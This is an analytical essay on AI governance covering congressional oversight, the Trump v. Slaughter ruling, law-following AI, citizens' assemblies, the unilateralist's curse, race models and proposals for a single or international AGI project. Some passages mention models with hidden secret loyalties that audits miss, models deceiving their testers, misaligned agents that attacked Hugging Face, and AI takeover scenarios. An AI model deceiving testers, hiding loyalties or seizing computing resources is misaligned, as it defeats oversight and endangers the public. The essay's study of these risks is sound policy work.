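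Legislators can question officials about secret programmes in closed session. Congress's intelligence committees do this regularly, and the most sensitive briefings may go to only eight members. The arrangement keeps secrets but can leave the overseers unable to assess or challenge what they hear. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller learned in such a briefing that the government was eavesdropping without warrants. In a handwritten letter to Vice President Dick Cheney, he said he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not evaluate the programme without consulting his staff. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the public did not learn of the programme for more than two years.

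Closed oversight of military AI would need at least a few technical staff with security clearances who can inspect the system themselves and tell members of Congress what the briefing left out. It would also need members who want to find problems. Democrats won the November 2026 midterm elections, so from January 2027 the president's opponents will be able to issue subpoenas. Committees led by his own party had less reason to issue them.

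Inspectors general work inside government departments but report to both Congress and the department's head. They can read classified files, and they have exposed misconduct that outsiders could not have proved. In 2014 the CIA's inspector general confirmed that agency employees had improperly gained access to computers used by Senate staff, who were investigating the agency's treatment of prisoners. But inspectors general are vulnerable because a president can remove them. Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025 without giving Congress the 30 days' notice that the law required. A judge later ruled the dismissals illegal but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

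Procurement rules apply before the government has the system. Congress could refuse to fund military AI unless the contract required tamper-resistant logs, testing by people outside the chain of command, and more than one supplier. These conditions are easier to enforce than a general ban on misuse, because an auditor can see whether the logs exist. But they would add delay, and the administration wants to go faster. Axios reports that a White House national security directive sets deadlines for buying and deploying AI across the military and intelligence agencies.

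### Trump v. Slaughter and an independent regulator

A Supreme Court ruling has largely prevented the United States from adopting an obvious answer, an expert AI agency whose heads the president cannot dismiss for an unwelcome decision. The country used to have many agencies with this protection. In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and another Democratic member of the FTC. The law allowed him to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and he claimed none of these.

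In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 6–3 on 29 June to uphold Rebecca Slaughter's dismissal from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed Congress to protect FTC members from being fired without cause. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, and that officials who write rules, investigate companies and enforce the law use that power, so the president must be able to remove them at will.

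Roberts presented this as a theory of accountability, in which officials answer to the president and the president answers to the people. He quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning from 1788 that dividing executive power among several people "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". Hamilton's point counts against small councils in general, because each member can blame the others. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands.

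Oversight is difficult when the president is the person who needs checking. Voters judge a president only once every four years, and a second-term president cannot run again. Voters also judge the whole record at once, from prices to wars, and cannot punish a secret decision about an AI model. Congress can impeach a president, but removal takes two-thirds of the Senate.

Under the ruling, the more power a federal AI regulator has, the less independent it can be. An agency that could demand evidence from companies, fine them and halt a training run would be exercising executive power, so if it stopped a project the president wanted, the president could replace its leaders the same day. The ruling also applies to the FTC, so Trump can remove Ferguson, who is investigating AI companies, at any time.

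The Government Accountability Office is a watchdog for Congress. Congress can remove its head, who serves a 15-year term, but the president cannot. The Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not execute the law, so the office could inspect the government's AI systems and publish what it found, but it could not order anyone to switch them off.

The court left open whether Congress may protect Federal Reserve officials from dismissal, and it has suggested that the Fed may follow a separate historical tradition. In a narrow ruling at the same time, it found that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve governor a proper chance to argue her case before firing her, as National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* explains. An AI regulator would have trouble claiming the same exception, since the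 United States has no comparable history of independent AI agencies. Congress could require the government to get approval from a court, whose judges have lifetime appointments, before it used certain AI systems. The president also cannot dismiss state regulators, which is another reason it matters whether Congress overrides state AI laws.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

If officials' independence is hard to protect, the AI itself could provide some of the restraint. In a 2025 article, *Law-Following AI*, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors propose that developers design AI agents to refuse to break the law. They worry about "AI henchmen", systems loyal enough to break the law for their principals. This matters most in government, where AI may replace soldiers and officials who would once have refused illegal orders.

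Soldiers must disobey a manifestly illegal order, such as one to shoot prisoners, but are expected to obey when an order's legality is merely doubtful. A law-following military AI could similarly compare orders with a defined list of grave crimes and constitutional limits, refuse clear violations, and send doubtful cases to a human lawyer or judge. It would also keep a record that the person who gave the order could not delete.

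One problem is deciding whose reading of the law an AI should follow. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers wrote opinions defending brutal interrogation methods, and the department later withdrew those opinions. An AI that accepted the government's legal advice would have carried out the interrogations. An AI that trusted its own judgement over everyone else's would have the powers of a judge and an army without having been elected. It could follow the courts instead, but a court may take months to rule, and someone staging a coup needs only a few days.

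The AI would also depend on the information people gave it. A plotter could forge a court order, or divide an illegal operation into steps that each looked harmless. One system might compile a list of addresses and another arrange transport, and neither would have information showing that the passengers were opposition politicians. Giving the AI more information would help it detect such schemes, but would also make it better at surveillance.

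Mistaken refusals could be just as troublesome. Suppose a military system receives a million orders, ten of them seriously unlawful. It refuses nine of the ten and wrongly refuses only one in a thousand of the rest. That makes about 1,000 wrong refusals, so fewer than 1% of its refusals are correct. Commanders would soon demand a way to override it, which would work just as well for the nine unlawful orders. Limiting refusals to a short list of extreme acts would reduce the false alarms, but a plotter could study the list for ways around it.

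The law itself may also be bad. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without it. Storm troopers had intimidated the deputies, and the Communist members were under arrest or in hiding, but an AI that checked only the vote might still have accepted the act as valid. An AI that obeys the law is therefore a better safeguard against a sudden seizure of power than against a group that changes the law first.

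The proposal also needs someone to check that the training worked and that nobody has since reversed it. Audits of models with secret loyalties suggest that outside tests could easily miss a hidden exception for one person. After *Slaughter*, the president could dismiss any federal executive official who did the checking. Testing by several bodies, including one that works for Congress, would be harder to corrupt, and a law against buying military AI without such testing would prevent the requirement from being dropped in a single contract negotiation. These difficulties are reasons not to let a refusing AI replace the humans who might also refuse, but they don't make it worse than an AI that obeys every order.

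### Capture, expertise and speed

Governments are also vulnerable as regulators because the industry they oversee is rich and has strong reasons to influence them. An earlier version of the June executive order would have allowed 90 days for voluntary review of a model. Trump postponed it, and the version he signed allowed 30. Politico, quoted in Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026), called this the AI industry's "latest victory". An industry-backed political fund ran advertisements against a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Kupor came to government from Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies.

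None of this proves capture, since a 30-day review may be long enough and a former investor may understand the industry's tricks. But secrecy makes capture harder to rule out. In August, Nolan (2026) reported complaints from companies that could not see the rules, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*. If only the largest developers know what the government wants, they gain an advantage over smaller rivals, and outsiders cannot tell whether the rules are strict.

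Governments also find it hard to hire people who could earn far more at the companies. The Commerce Department has a centre, CAISI, that tests AI models, but the June order gave it no role, and a spokesperson would not tell Axios why. An expert quoted in the same report argued that the government needs its own capacity to evaluate models because companies have commercial reasons to exaggerate what theirs can do. Companies have equally good reasons to understate the risks. A regulator without its own testers would have to rely on the companies' claims about both.

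Legislation is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the first draft had no rules for general-purpose models. The powers to enforce rules for those models arrived more than five years after the proposal. Officials can act much faster when a law already gives them the power, as the export controls on Anthropic showed, but that decision was not easy to question. Legislatures could grant emergency powers in advance and limit them to short orders that lapse unless a court renews them.

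The case for giving governments a role despite all this is that no other body has legal force. Evaluators can publish, boards can vote and employees can resign, but none of them can make an unwilling company open its files or turn off its computers. A captured regulator may fail to use these powers for years, but if the law requires companies to file incident reports with it, those reports will still be available when a new government, a court or a congressional committee investigates. Under a voluntary arrangement, a company can choose not to produce any reports.

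## Public participation in decisions about AI

Voters choose a legislature on many issues at once, so elections reveal little about how much risk from AI they would accept. Some companies and governments have therefore asked members of the public directly. Their trials have changed a few principles in company documents and produced many recommendations, but none let the public decide anything about a frontier model.

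### Four arrangements that people call democratic

People use the word "democratic" for at least four arrangements, which differ in who takes part and whether anyone has to act on the result.

| Arrangement | Who is represented | What it can decide | Who must obey |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Election of those who decide | Eligible voters in one country | Who holds office and makes the law | Everyone under that law |
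| Consultation | Whoever responds | Nothing, since it only collects opinions | Nobody |
| Deliberation by a random sample | A cross-section of the population, among those willing to come | Recommendations on a set question | Usually nobody, unless someone has promised a vote |
| Seats for organised interests | Companies, unions, charities, academics and others with a seat | Usually advice or standards | Usually nobody, though contracts can bind members |

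Elections have the most legal force, but they leave out foreigners, who would share in any catastrophe that an American company caused.

Multi-stakeholder governance gives seats to organised interests. For example, a British government panel on responsible AI draws on public-sector workers, industry, academia and civil society, and its job is to advise, according to its chair, Tennison (2026), in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*. Multi-stakeholder bodies can also make binding rules. ICANN, which manages the internet's domain names, does this through contracts with the companies that sell the names.

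Whoever chooses the participants also decides how much weight each interest gets. The US Senate held nine forums on AI in 2023, and Kak and Myers West, who lead the research institute AI Now, called them a "closed door industry-dominated process" that served to delay regulation. *Reimagining Democracy for AI* suggests letting a representative group of citizens hear the organised interests and then judge between them, as a jury does.

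### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic trains Claude partly by having a model compare its own answers with the principles in Claude's constitution. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, let members of the public draft their own constitution. About 1,000 Americans used a website to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals, submitting 1,127 statements and casting 38,252 votes. The researchers kept the statements with broad support, merged duplicates and rewrote the remaining statements as principles. They then trained a small model on these principles and, for comparison, a second model on Anthropic's own constitution.

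The two constitutions overlapped by about half. The public's constitution put more weight on impartiality and on meeting the needs of people with disabilities. The models did about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias. The political theorist Hélène Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, takes this as evidence that public input can improve a model as well as make it more legitimate. One pair of small models is weak evidence for that conclusion, and principles that stressed impartiality might have reduced bias whoever wrote them. *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated how far a model trained this way follows any particular principle in its constitution.

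*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the method is a kind of majority rule. The researchers reduced the risk that minorities would be outvoted by favouring statements with support in each main opinion group, but a minority too small to register as a group could still lose every vote.

Anthropic did not sell the experimental model, but in March 2024 it said it had added a principle on disability rights from the experiment to Claude's constitution. Claude's users had no part in writing the new constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026. Landemore says a small internal team wrote it with help from some outside experts and Claude itself.

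### OpenAI's grants and its survey of 2025

In 2023, OpenAI offered grants for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, in its words "within the bounds defined by the law" (Fortune, 2023). The ten teams it chose from nearly 1,000 applicants built prototypes, but OpenAI had said at the outset that it did not intend the results to be binding. Landemore, who advised the programme, complains that it was far smaller than OpenAI's reach would have allowed.

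The company's next large attempt concerned its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Each participant read between 5 and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each and explained the ranking. A separate AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec. The participants' rankings agreed with the model's about 80% of the time. If OpenAI counted agreement over pairs of answers, random guessing would have scored 50%, which makes the 80% less impressive. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

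OpenAI's researchers, partly with the help of AI, turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec. Internal reviewers then adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest. They weighed dangers that a participant looking at a single answer would not see, such as mass political persuasion. This was reasonable, but it left the company to judge its own reasons for overruling the public. OpenAI did not ask the participants whether the final wording reflected what they had meant. It also said it was less likely to adopt changes to the Model Spec's highest-authority rules, which no user or customer can override, so the public had the least influence over those rules.

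In the table's terms, the survey was a consultation, because participants did not discuss the questions with anyone else and, as OpenAI acknowledges, did not weigh one principle against another.

### The assembly in Snohomish County

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lot, who hear from experts, discuss a question and vote on recommendations. Snohomish County, north of Seattle, held one in spring 2026 on how the county government should use AI. Jillian Youngblood, who directs the nonprofit that ran it, says in HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI’s robots* (2026) that ordinary public meetings tend to attract "professional citizens" and people angry about something, and to leave out working families.

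KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) describes how a panel of residents drafted proposals for the county's AI policy. The organisers mailed invitations to thousands of residents and chose 29 of those who replied so that the group resembled the county's population. Members received $500 each. Over three weekends they questioned specialists, reviewed a list of the AI tools the county already used and drafted proposals, 35 of which received the 80% support needed to pass. Members wanted humans to make all final decisions, staff to disclose when AI had helped to answer a resident's email, and a new oversight board to classify each system by risk.

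A proposal that the county should not use AI to replace whole departments failed with 79% support. If all 29 members voted, that was 23 votes, and one more would have passed it. Chance has a large effect on close results in a group this small, since even a simple random sample of 29 has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points. This sample also came only from people willing to give up three weekends. An assembly is better evidence of which arguments people still accept after discussion than of the exact share of the public that would agree with them.

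Snohomish County Council formally recognised the civic assembly's work on AI in July (Richmond, 2026, *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*). Councillors had promised only to consider putting the recommendations into law. The European Commission made a similarly weak commitment to a panel of about 150 randomly selected citizens, who discussed AI among other subjects in autumn 2026 and made 23 recommendations. It said these would "inform" its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*.

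Some residents of nearby Seattle got a binding result by a less representative method. In spring 2026, four companies proposed five large data centres there, which would have used electricity equal to a third of the city's current demand. *We're Not a Company Town*, published by Common Dreams, reports that more than 98,000 people sent letters calling for a pause, and that the city council voted 9–0 in June for a one-year moratorium. The letter-writers were self-selected, and activist groups had organised them. But they were writing to elected officials who could refuse permits and would want their votes again.

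### How Ireland connected an assembly to a vote

Ireland shows how an assembly's advice can lead to a binding decision. In 2016 its parliament set up an assembly of 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, to consider, among other things, the constitution's near-total ban on abortion. Parliament arranged in advance for one of its committees to examine the assembly's report, and required the government to respond to each recommendation. In April 2017, after five weekends on the subject, 64% of the members who voted favoured allowing abortion for any reason. The committee largely agreed, the government called a referendum, and in May 2018 the public voted to remove the ban by 66.4% to 33.6%. Parliament passed the new abortion law that December.

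The assembly did not make the decision itself, but it influenced the outcome because other people had to respond to its report and only a referendum can change the Irish constitution. Voters could also have refused the change. In March 2024 they heavily rejected two amendments on family and care that had grown out of a later assembly's work, although the government had changed the wording.

No company or government has made an arrangement like this for a citizens' assembly on frontier AI. Anthropic could promise to put an assembly's principles to its board and publish the board's reasons for rejecting any of them. A legislature could go further by promising a vote on a bill. Politicians can break such promises, as Emmanuel Macron did after telling the 150 members of France's climate convention that he would pass on their proposals "without filter". But a specific public promise makes an assembly's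 proposals more embarrassing to ignore.

### Opinion polls and Mackenzie Austin's proposal

Austin, writing in October 2026, says any system of AI governance must at least be representative, transparent and accountable. She sees an opportunity for the companies to fulfil their stated commitment to democratic governance. An assembly could be representative, but it would also need to publish its reasons to be transparent. For accountability, someone would need the power to question the people who carry out its decisions and impose consequences on them.

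Austin argues, partly from polls, that the public wants something different. In one poll, 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63% favoured pausing AI development and data centre construction so that safeguards could be put in place. In another, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

The wording matters a great deal. The phrase "even if it slows down AI development" gives respondents one cost to weigh, which makes their answers more informative than if the question had included none. It does not mention that China might pull ahead, the cost American officials talk about most. As Austin summarises it, the question about a pause combined two things, so a respondent who mainly objected to a data centre near home could have said yes. More people favoured a pause than immediate regulation, which is odd because a pause would ordinarily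 be more drastic. Some respondents may have imagined a voluntary pause, or may not have thought about how anyone would enforce one.

In a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries, majorities in every country supported an independent authority to oversee generative AI, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain, according to Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety*. Support for strict rules on AI at work fell sharply when people read that new jobs would appear alongside the losses. Because opinions depend this much on what people have just read, polls are good evidence that most people do not want AI companies left unregulated, but poor evidence about which rule, threshold or institution they would choose after hearing the alternatives.

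### Setting acceptable risk and estimating it

The most common objection to involving the public is that most people know too little about AI. This objection applies to questions of fact, such as how likely a disaster is, but not to value judgements, such as how much risk is worth taking. The decision to go ahead with a dangerous project depends on both.

Suppose that a project would bring a benefit worth B if it went well and a loss worth L if it ended in catastrophe, and that the chance of catastrophe is p. It is worth doing on average if (1 − p)B is greater than pL, or in other words if

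p < B/(B + L).

Someone who thinks the catastrophe would be 99 times as bad as the benefit is good should accept a risk of up to 1 in 100, while someone who thinks it would be 9,999 times as bad should accept only 1 in 10,000. They could agree about every test result and still disagree about whether to train the model. Specialists can estimate the probability of catastrophe, but their training gives them no special authority to judge how bad it would be compared with the benefit, a point central to Dahl's objection to expert rule. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, divides the work in the same way, with the public setting values and priorities and experts putting them into practice.

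Britain has treated setting a limit on nuclear risk and checking whether a reactor meets it as separate tasks. After a long public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, the Health and Safety Executive published figures in 1988 for how much risk people should have to tolerate, and invited comments. It suggested that a large industrial plant should expose no member of the public to a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year. Engineers could then estimate whether a particular design met the limit. Officials chose the figure, but an assembly could have debated it without knowing how to design a reactor.

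The division is less clean than the formula suggests. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists cannot avoid value judgements, because how much evidence they should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Suppose an assembly sets a limit of 1 in 10,000 and evaluators put the risk from a model somewhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, so the model may or may not be within the limit. Somebody has to decide whether to treat it as within the limit. An assembly could decide this too, for example by requiring the whole range to fall below the limit.

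Nobody can yet estimate the risk from a frontier model precisely, so a company could meet almost any numerical limit on risk by producing an optimistic estimate. Until the estimates improve, the public would do better to set conditions that outsiders can check. For example, an assembly could say that if testers catch a model deceiving them, the company may not use it to build its successor until an outside evaluator is satisfied with the explanation for the deception.

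Citizens would also make mistakes. The wording of a gamble affects their answers as much as it affects experts' answers. A citizens' assembly at least has time to see the same choice described in two ways before it votes.

### Delay, secrecy and manipulation

Deliberation is slow. Snohomish County took about a year from the council's decision to hold an assembly to the final report. Landemore proposes to save time by working in stages. AI systems would first interview very large numbers of people and produce a draft within months, which online discussions and then national and global assemblies would correct. In 2025 Anthropic showed that such interviews are feasible by using AI to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. But the company wrote the questions and interviewed only Claude users. Even a fast assembly could not respond to an emergency, so it could only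 decide beforehand what the people on duty should do.

An assembly is larger than a small council and so more likely to leak secret evidence, which limits what it can judge. American courts face a similar problem when they try spies before ordinary juries, and a judge can approve an unclassified summary in place of a secret document. An assembly on AI could work from summaries too, but whoever wrote them would greatly influence the outcome. Embedded evaluators would be better authors than the company. Members would also need the right to call witnesses. In Snohomish, several assembly members asked why they could not question the county staff who would have to follow their rules. The county said it had kept staff away to protect the assembly's independence.

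Random selection makes it hard for organised groups to pack an assembly, but they can still influence what it hears. Leaders of AI companies were among the speakers at the Snohomish assembly. The organisers also controlled the agenda, and when some members wanted more time on the environmental effects of data centres, facilitators kept returning them to the county's own use of AI. The members wrote their environmental proposals in their own time, and the organisers eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. An AI company that paid for an assembly and set its question could keep the discussion away from the company's training runs without lying.

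AI makes it easier to flood public consultations with fake comments. Even before modern chatbots, New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments sent to American regulators about internet rules in 2017 were fake. An assembly that meets in person can confirm that its members are real people, but they may still ask chatbots for opinions between sessions. The risk of distortion is greater if AI also summarises the public's views. Landemore cites an investigation by The Economist, which compared 25 frontier models with a survey of people in 88 countries and found that the models' apparent values were often more extreme than the average respondent's. She suggests using several models and having people check the results. Independent researchers could also publish the original answers so that anyone could check a summary against them.

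### Which decisions suit the public

The frontier AI decision best suited to public participation is whom a model should obey and what it must refuse no matter who asks. The question is mostly about values, the answer can be public, and a few months' delay does little harm. An assembly could decide, for instance, that no model may help its maker's chief executive evade the board, or that military AI must refuse to act against a legislature. Engineers would then have to find out whether they could train a model to comply.

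An assembly could also set general limits on acceptable risk and decide which kinds of customers may use dangerous capabilities. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, a 2026 essay by Landemore and Taiwan's former digital minister Audrey Tang, argues for a global assembly on the speed of AI development. It argues that evaluators cannot reassure a rival company or government if AI companies engage them and they apply those companies' own risk thresholds. Rivals might more easily accept thresholds set by an independent assembly, but the assembly would still depend on inspectors to find out whether anyone was keeping to them.

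The public is badly placed to decide whether a strange test result reveals a hidden aim, whether to stop a training run immediately, or how to repair a security flaw. These decisions need specialists with access to the model, and some are too urgent for public deliberation. The public and specialists could share decisions about releasing a model. An assembly could write the conditions for release, and a specialist body could decide whether a particular model met them.

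Citizens could also review a council's decisions afterwards. A panel chosen by lot could meet once a year, read the published summaries and publicly question council members about the decisions that look worst. The panelists would have no industry careers or shares to protect. On its own the panel could only embarrass the council, so a legislature would have to require council members to attend, and commit itself to voting on any recommendation to dismiss one of them.

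## One project, several companies or an international body

If a council halts a dangerous training run at one company, a competitor outside its authority may start a similar run soon after. Having a single developer would solve that problem, but it would leave no competitors to test the developer's models, hire its unhappy staff or resist it if it abused its power.

### The unilateralist's curse

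Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe what goes wrong when any one of several actors can take a risky step alone. Suppose that five developers are each considering a step that is in fact dangerous, such as letting a model design its successor without supervision. Each wrongly judges the step safe with probability 0.2, independently of the others. The step happens if even one of them makes this mistake, and the probability of that is

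1 − (1 − 0.2)⁵ = 1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67.

With one developer the figure would be 20%, and with ten, 89%. No developer in the example is greedy or reckless, but the step happens too often because the most optimistic of the five decides for everyone.

The rule for combining the five judgements matters more than how good each one is. Suppose that each developer also misjudges a safe step as dangerous with probability 0.2:

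| Who has to agree | A dangerous step goes ahead | A safe step does not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any one developer | 67% | 0.03% |
| A majority | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| All five | 0.03% | 67% |

The bottom row shows the reverse problem, where any one member can block a good decision. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the UN Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto.

Real developers do not err independently, since they read the same research and run similar tests. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a dangerous step would fall from 67% to 20%. Shared mistakes made the majority-vote council less reliable, but here they reduce the danger because a developer is less likely to be wrong when the others are right. However, a developer in a race has a motive to believe that the next step is safe, so its error rate may be higher than 0.2.

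In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) suggest that everyone able to take a step should vote on it and accept the result, though they see difficulties with this. The voters might be three companies, while the step affects millions of people who have no vote. A company might also vote while intending to go ahead whatever the result. A national law can bind every company in a country, but each country can still decide alone, as the companies could before, and the one with the most favorable view of the step will probably allow it.

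They also concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds its reply on this concession. The reply is more convincing for leaks and scientific ideas than for frontier AI, because society could usually discard a bad idea later but may not be able to do the same with a model that escapes its developer's control.

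Another reply, *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, points out that an actor who knows about the curse can allow for it by demanding stronger evidence before going ahead. Bostrom and his co-authors had calculated that if each actor's estimate is typically off by 1, a careful actor should act only when the step seems worth at least 0.54 with two actors, or at least 1 with four. The calculation assumes that everybody follows this rule. A company that expects its rivals to ignore the rule may see little point in following it alone.

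### A model of the race

The curse arises even among people who are in no hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) adds competition, modelling n teams that race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or "enmity", measures how much it minds losing.

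Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth se more to the team than letting a rival win. But the cut also makes disaster more likely in the cases where the team would have won anyway, at a cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when s = μ/(en), so

chance of disaster = 1 − μ/(en),

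or zero if μ is at least en. When μ is large, skill counts for more than cutting corners, and the race is safer.

If every team knows everyone's capability, the most capable team always wins, but it has to cut its safety when another team is close behind. With μ set to 1, the chances of disaster are:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capabilities | Every team knows all capabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
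| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% |

In this model, disaster is more likely when there are more teams, more enmity between them, or more information about one another. The effect of information raises a concern about Kokotajlo's proposal that companies publish their best internal test scores, since a company that learned its rival had almost caught up might rush. However, the teams in the model learn only about capability, and a company that could also see its rival taking the same precautions might feel able to slow down.

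The percentages are not forecasts, because they depend on the strong assumptions that the first AI settles everything, safety work always slows development, and no regulator or customer punishes carelessness. If rivals can catch up a few months later, a company loses less by coming second and has less reason to take risks. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) also points out that competition can improve safety. Companies may examine one another's models, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference.

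### A single national project

In the model, merging the teams would end the race. Some people want the US government to bring all Western AGI development into one project. Forethought's analysis tentatively concludes that this would probably be bad, but finds the question very unclear.

A merger would end most of the racing between American companies, but could speed up the race with China. Pooling the companies' computers might give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to pause later, but China might respond by merging its own projects. Pausing would also be politically hard for a project that Congress had funded to beat China, even with a comfortable lead.

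The effect on theft is just as uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to protect and could call on the government's best security experts. But it would also be a more valuable target than any one company, so foreign spies would probably attack it earlier and harder. The government could instead require several companies to have strong security, or provide it for them.

Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No rival would have both the expertise and the motive to expose the project's wrongdoing or find a secret loyalty in its models. The project would not need to sell its best models to keep customers, and it would work closely with the president. Rules could compensate for this, such as an obligation to let many companies sell access to the project's models. But the project's leaders could drop those rules once they were powerful enough,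 whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling its products to survive.

In the example of the five developers, having a single project lowers the chance of a dangerous step from 67% to 20%. But if that project is wrong, there may be no one else with a similar model who could notice.

Some arrangements fall between one project and several. A public project could do only the pretraining and safety testing, then share its models with companies that adapt and sell them. Or several companies could keep developing models, but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable one. A government could also limit the leader's advantage without eliminating it, by making the leader sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. However, every sale would create another copy that could be stolen.

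Forethought's verdict partly depends on how likely AI itself is to take over. Forethought puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Someone who thought the chance was 50% might accept a greater risk of dictatorship in return for a slower, more careful project. They would still have to believe that a government racing China would use its monopoly to go slowly.

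### International projects and open investment

Proposals for a "CERN for AI" take their name from the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva. Governments pay for CERN jointly, and each member state has one vote on its council. A similar AI laboratory could do safety research that no company wants to pay for. But CERN never stopped anyone else from building a particle accelerator, and if the AI laboratory built frontier systems while companies continued to build their own, it would add another competitor.

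The Multinational AGI Consortium, which Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed in 2023, would avoid this by being the only body allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would share the benefits and enforce a ban on anyone else developing it. The plan deals with both the race and the curse, as long as the ban works in every country that has large data centres. One precedent is discouraging, because the Soviet Union rejected a 1946 United States proposal for an international authority that would own the most dangerous atomic facilities, with no veto to protect violators from punishment.

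An international monopoly would also be extremely powerful. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* raises the possibility that, after a large enough intelligence explosion, the first project to build AGI becomes a de facto world government. No single country could easily use an international project against the others, but nobody outside it would be strong enough to resist if the members' representatives agreed among themselves.

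Voting rules are another obstacle. The United States has little reason to give up its lead for one vote among dozens, and giving every member a veto could prevent the project from acting in an emergency. In Forethought's podcast, the researcher Rose Hadshar discusses Intelsat as an alternative. Countries founded Intelsat in 1964 to run communications satellites as a commercial service. The American member began with about 61% of the votes but needed some support from other members for important decisions. A similar arrangement might persuade the United States to join, but countries outside it, especially China, would probably see it as an American project with allies.

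Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* comes with a draft treaty in plain English. The paper tentatively finds such a project feasible and desirable, but its author expects the details to be wrong and does not plan to continue this line of research.

In Nick Bostrom's 2025 Open Global Investment model, one or more existing companies would develop AGI under rules set by their government. People and governments around the world could buy shares, with better protection against expropriation, and the companies would strengthen their internal governance. The model's main attraction is that it needs no new laboratory or world treaty, which matters if AGI arrives soon. A foreign government that owned part of the leading company would also share in its success and so have less reason to sabotage it, which corresponds to a lower e in the race model.

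Anthropic's share sale shows the weakness of relying on ownership. Its founders kept a majority of the general votes, so foreign investors can own part of the company without being able to stop it. Even if their votes counted equally, richer countries could buy more of them, and a country too poor to buy shares would have no say. The company's home government could also seize control in a crisis, whatever it had promised to foreigners.

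### Publishing the weights

Power is most dispersed when a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone with enough computing power can then run, study or change the model without the developer's permission, and no council can keep it for itself.

Publishing a model also removes stop authority, because the developer cannot recall the copies. People can train a published model to ignore its safeguards. If 1,000 groups obtain a model and each has an independent 0.1% chance of using it to cause a catastrophe, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. The decision to publish is also subject to the curse, because one developer out of five can give everyone a capability that the other four chose to withhold.

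Publishing a model's weights does not make everyone equal, because a rich company can run thousands of copies while a university runs one, and a developer can publish one model and keep a better one. Publication therefore does the most good for models well behind the frontier, after defenders have had time to prepare for their capabilities. Companies that sell closed models have a commercial reason to exaggerate the dangers of open ones. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* suggests that open models may be the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI.

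### An agreement to slow down

Companies that stay separate could still agree not to race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that they must improve their models' capabilities more slowly, partly because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer of 2026. He also worries that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as misaligned as those that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over much of the internet's computers. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he believes that even "an extra year or two" now would greatly reduce the risk.

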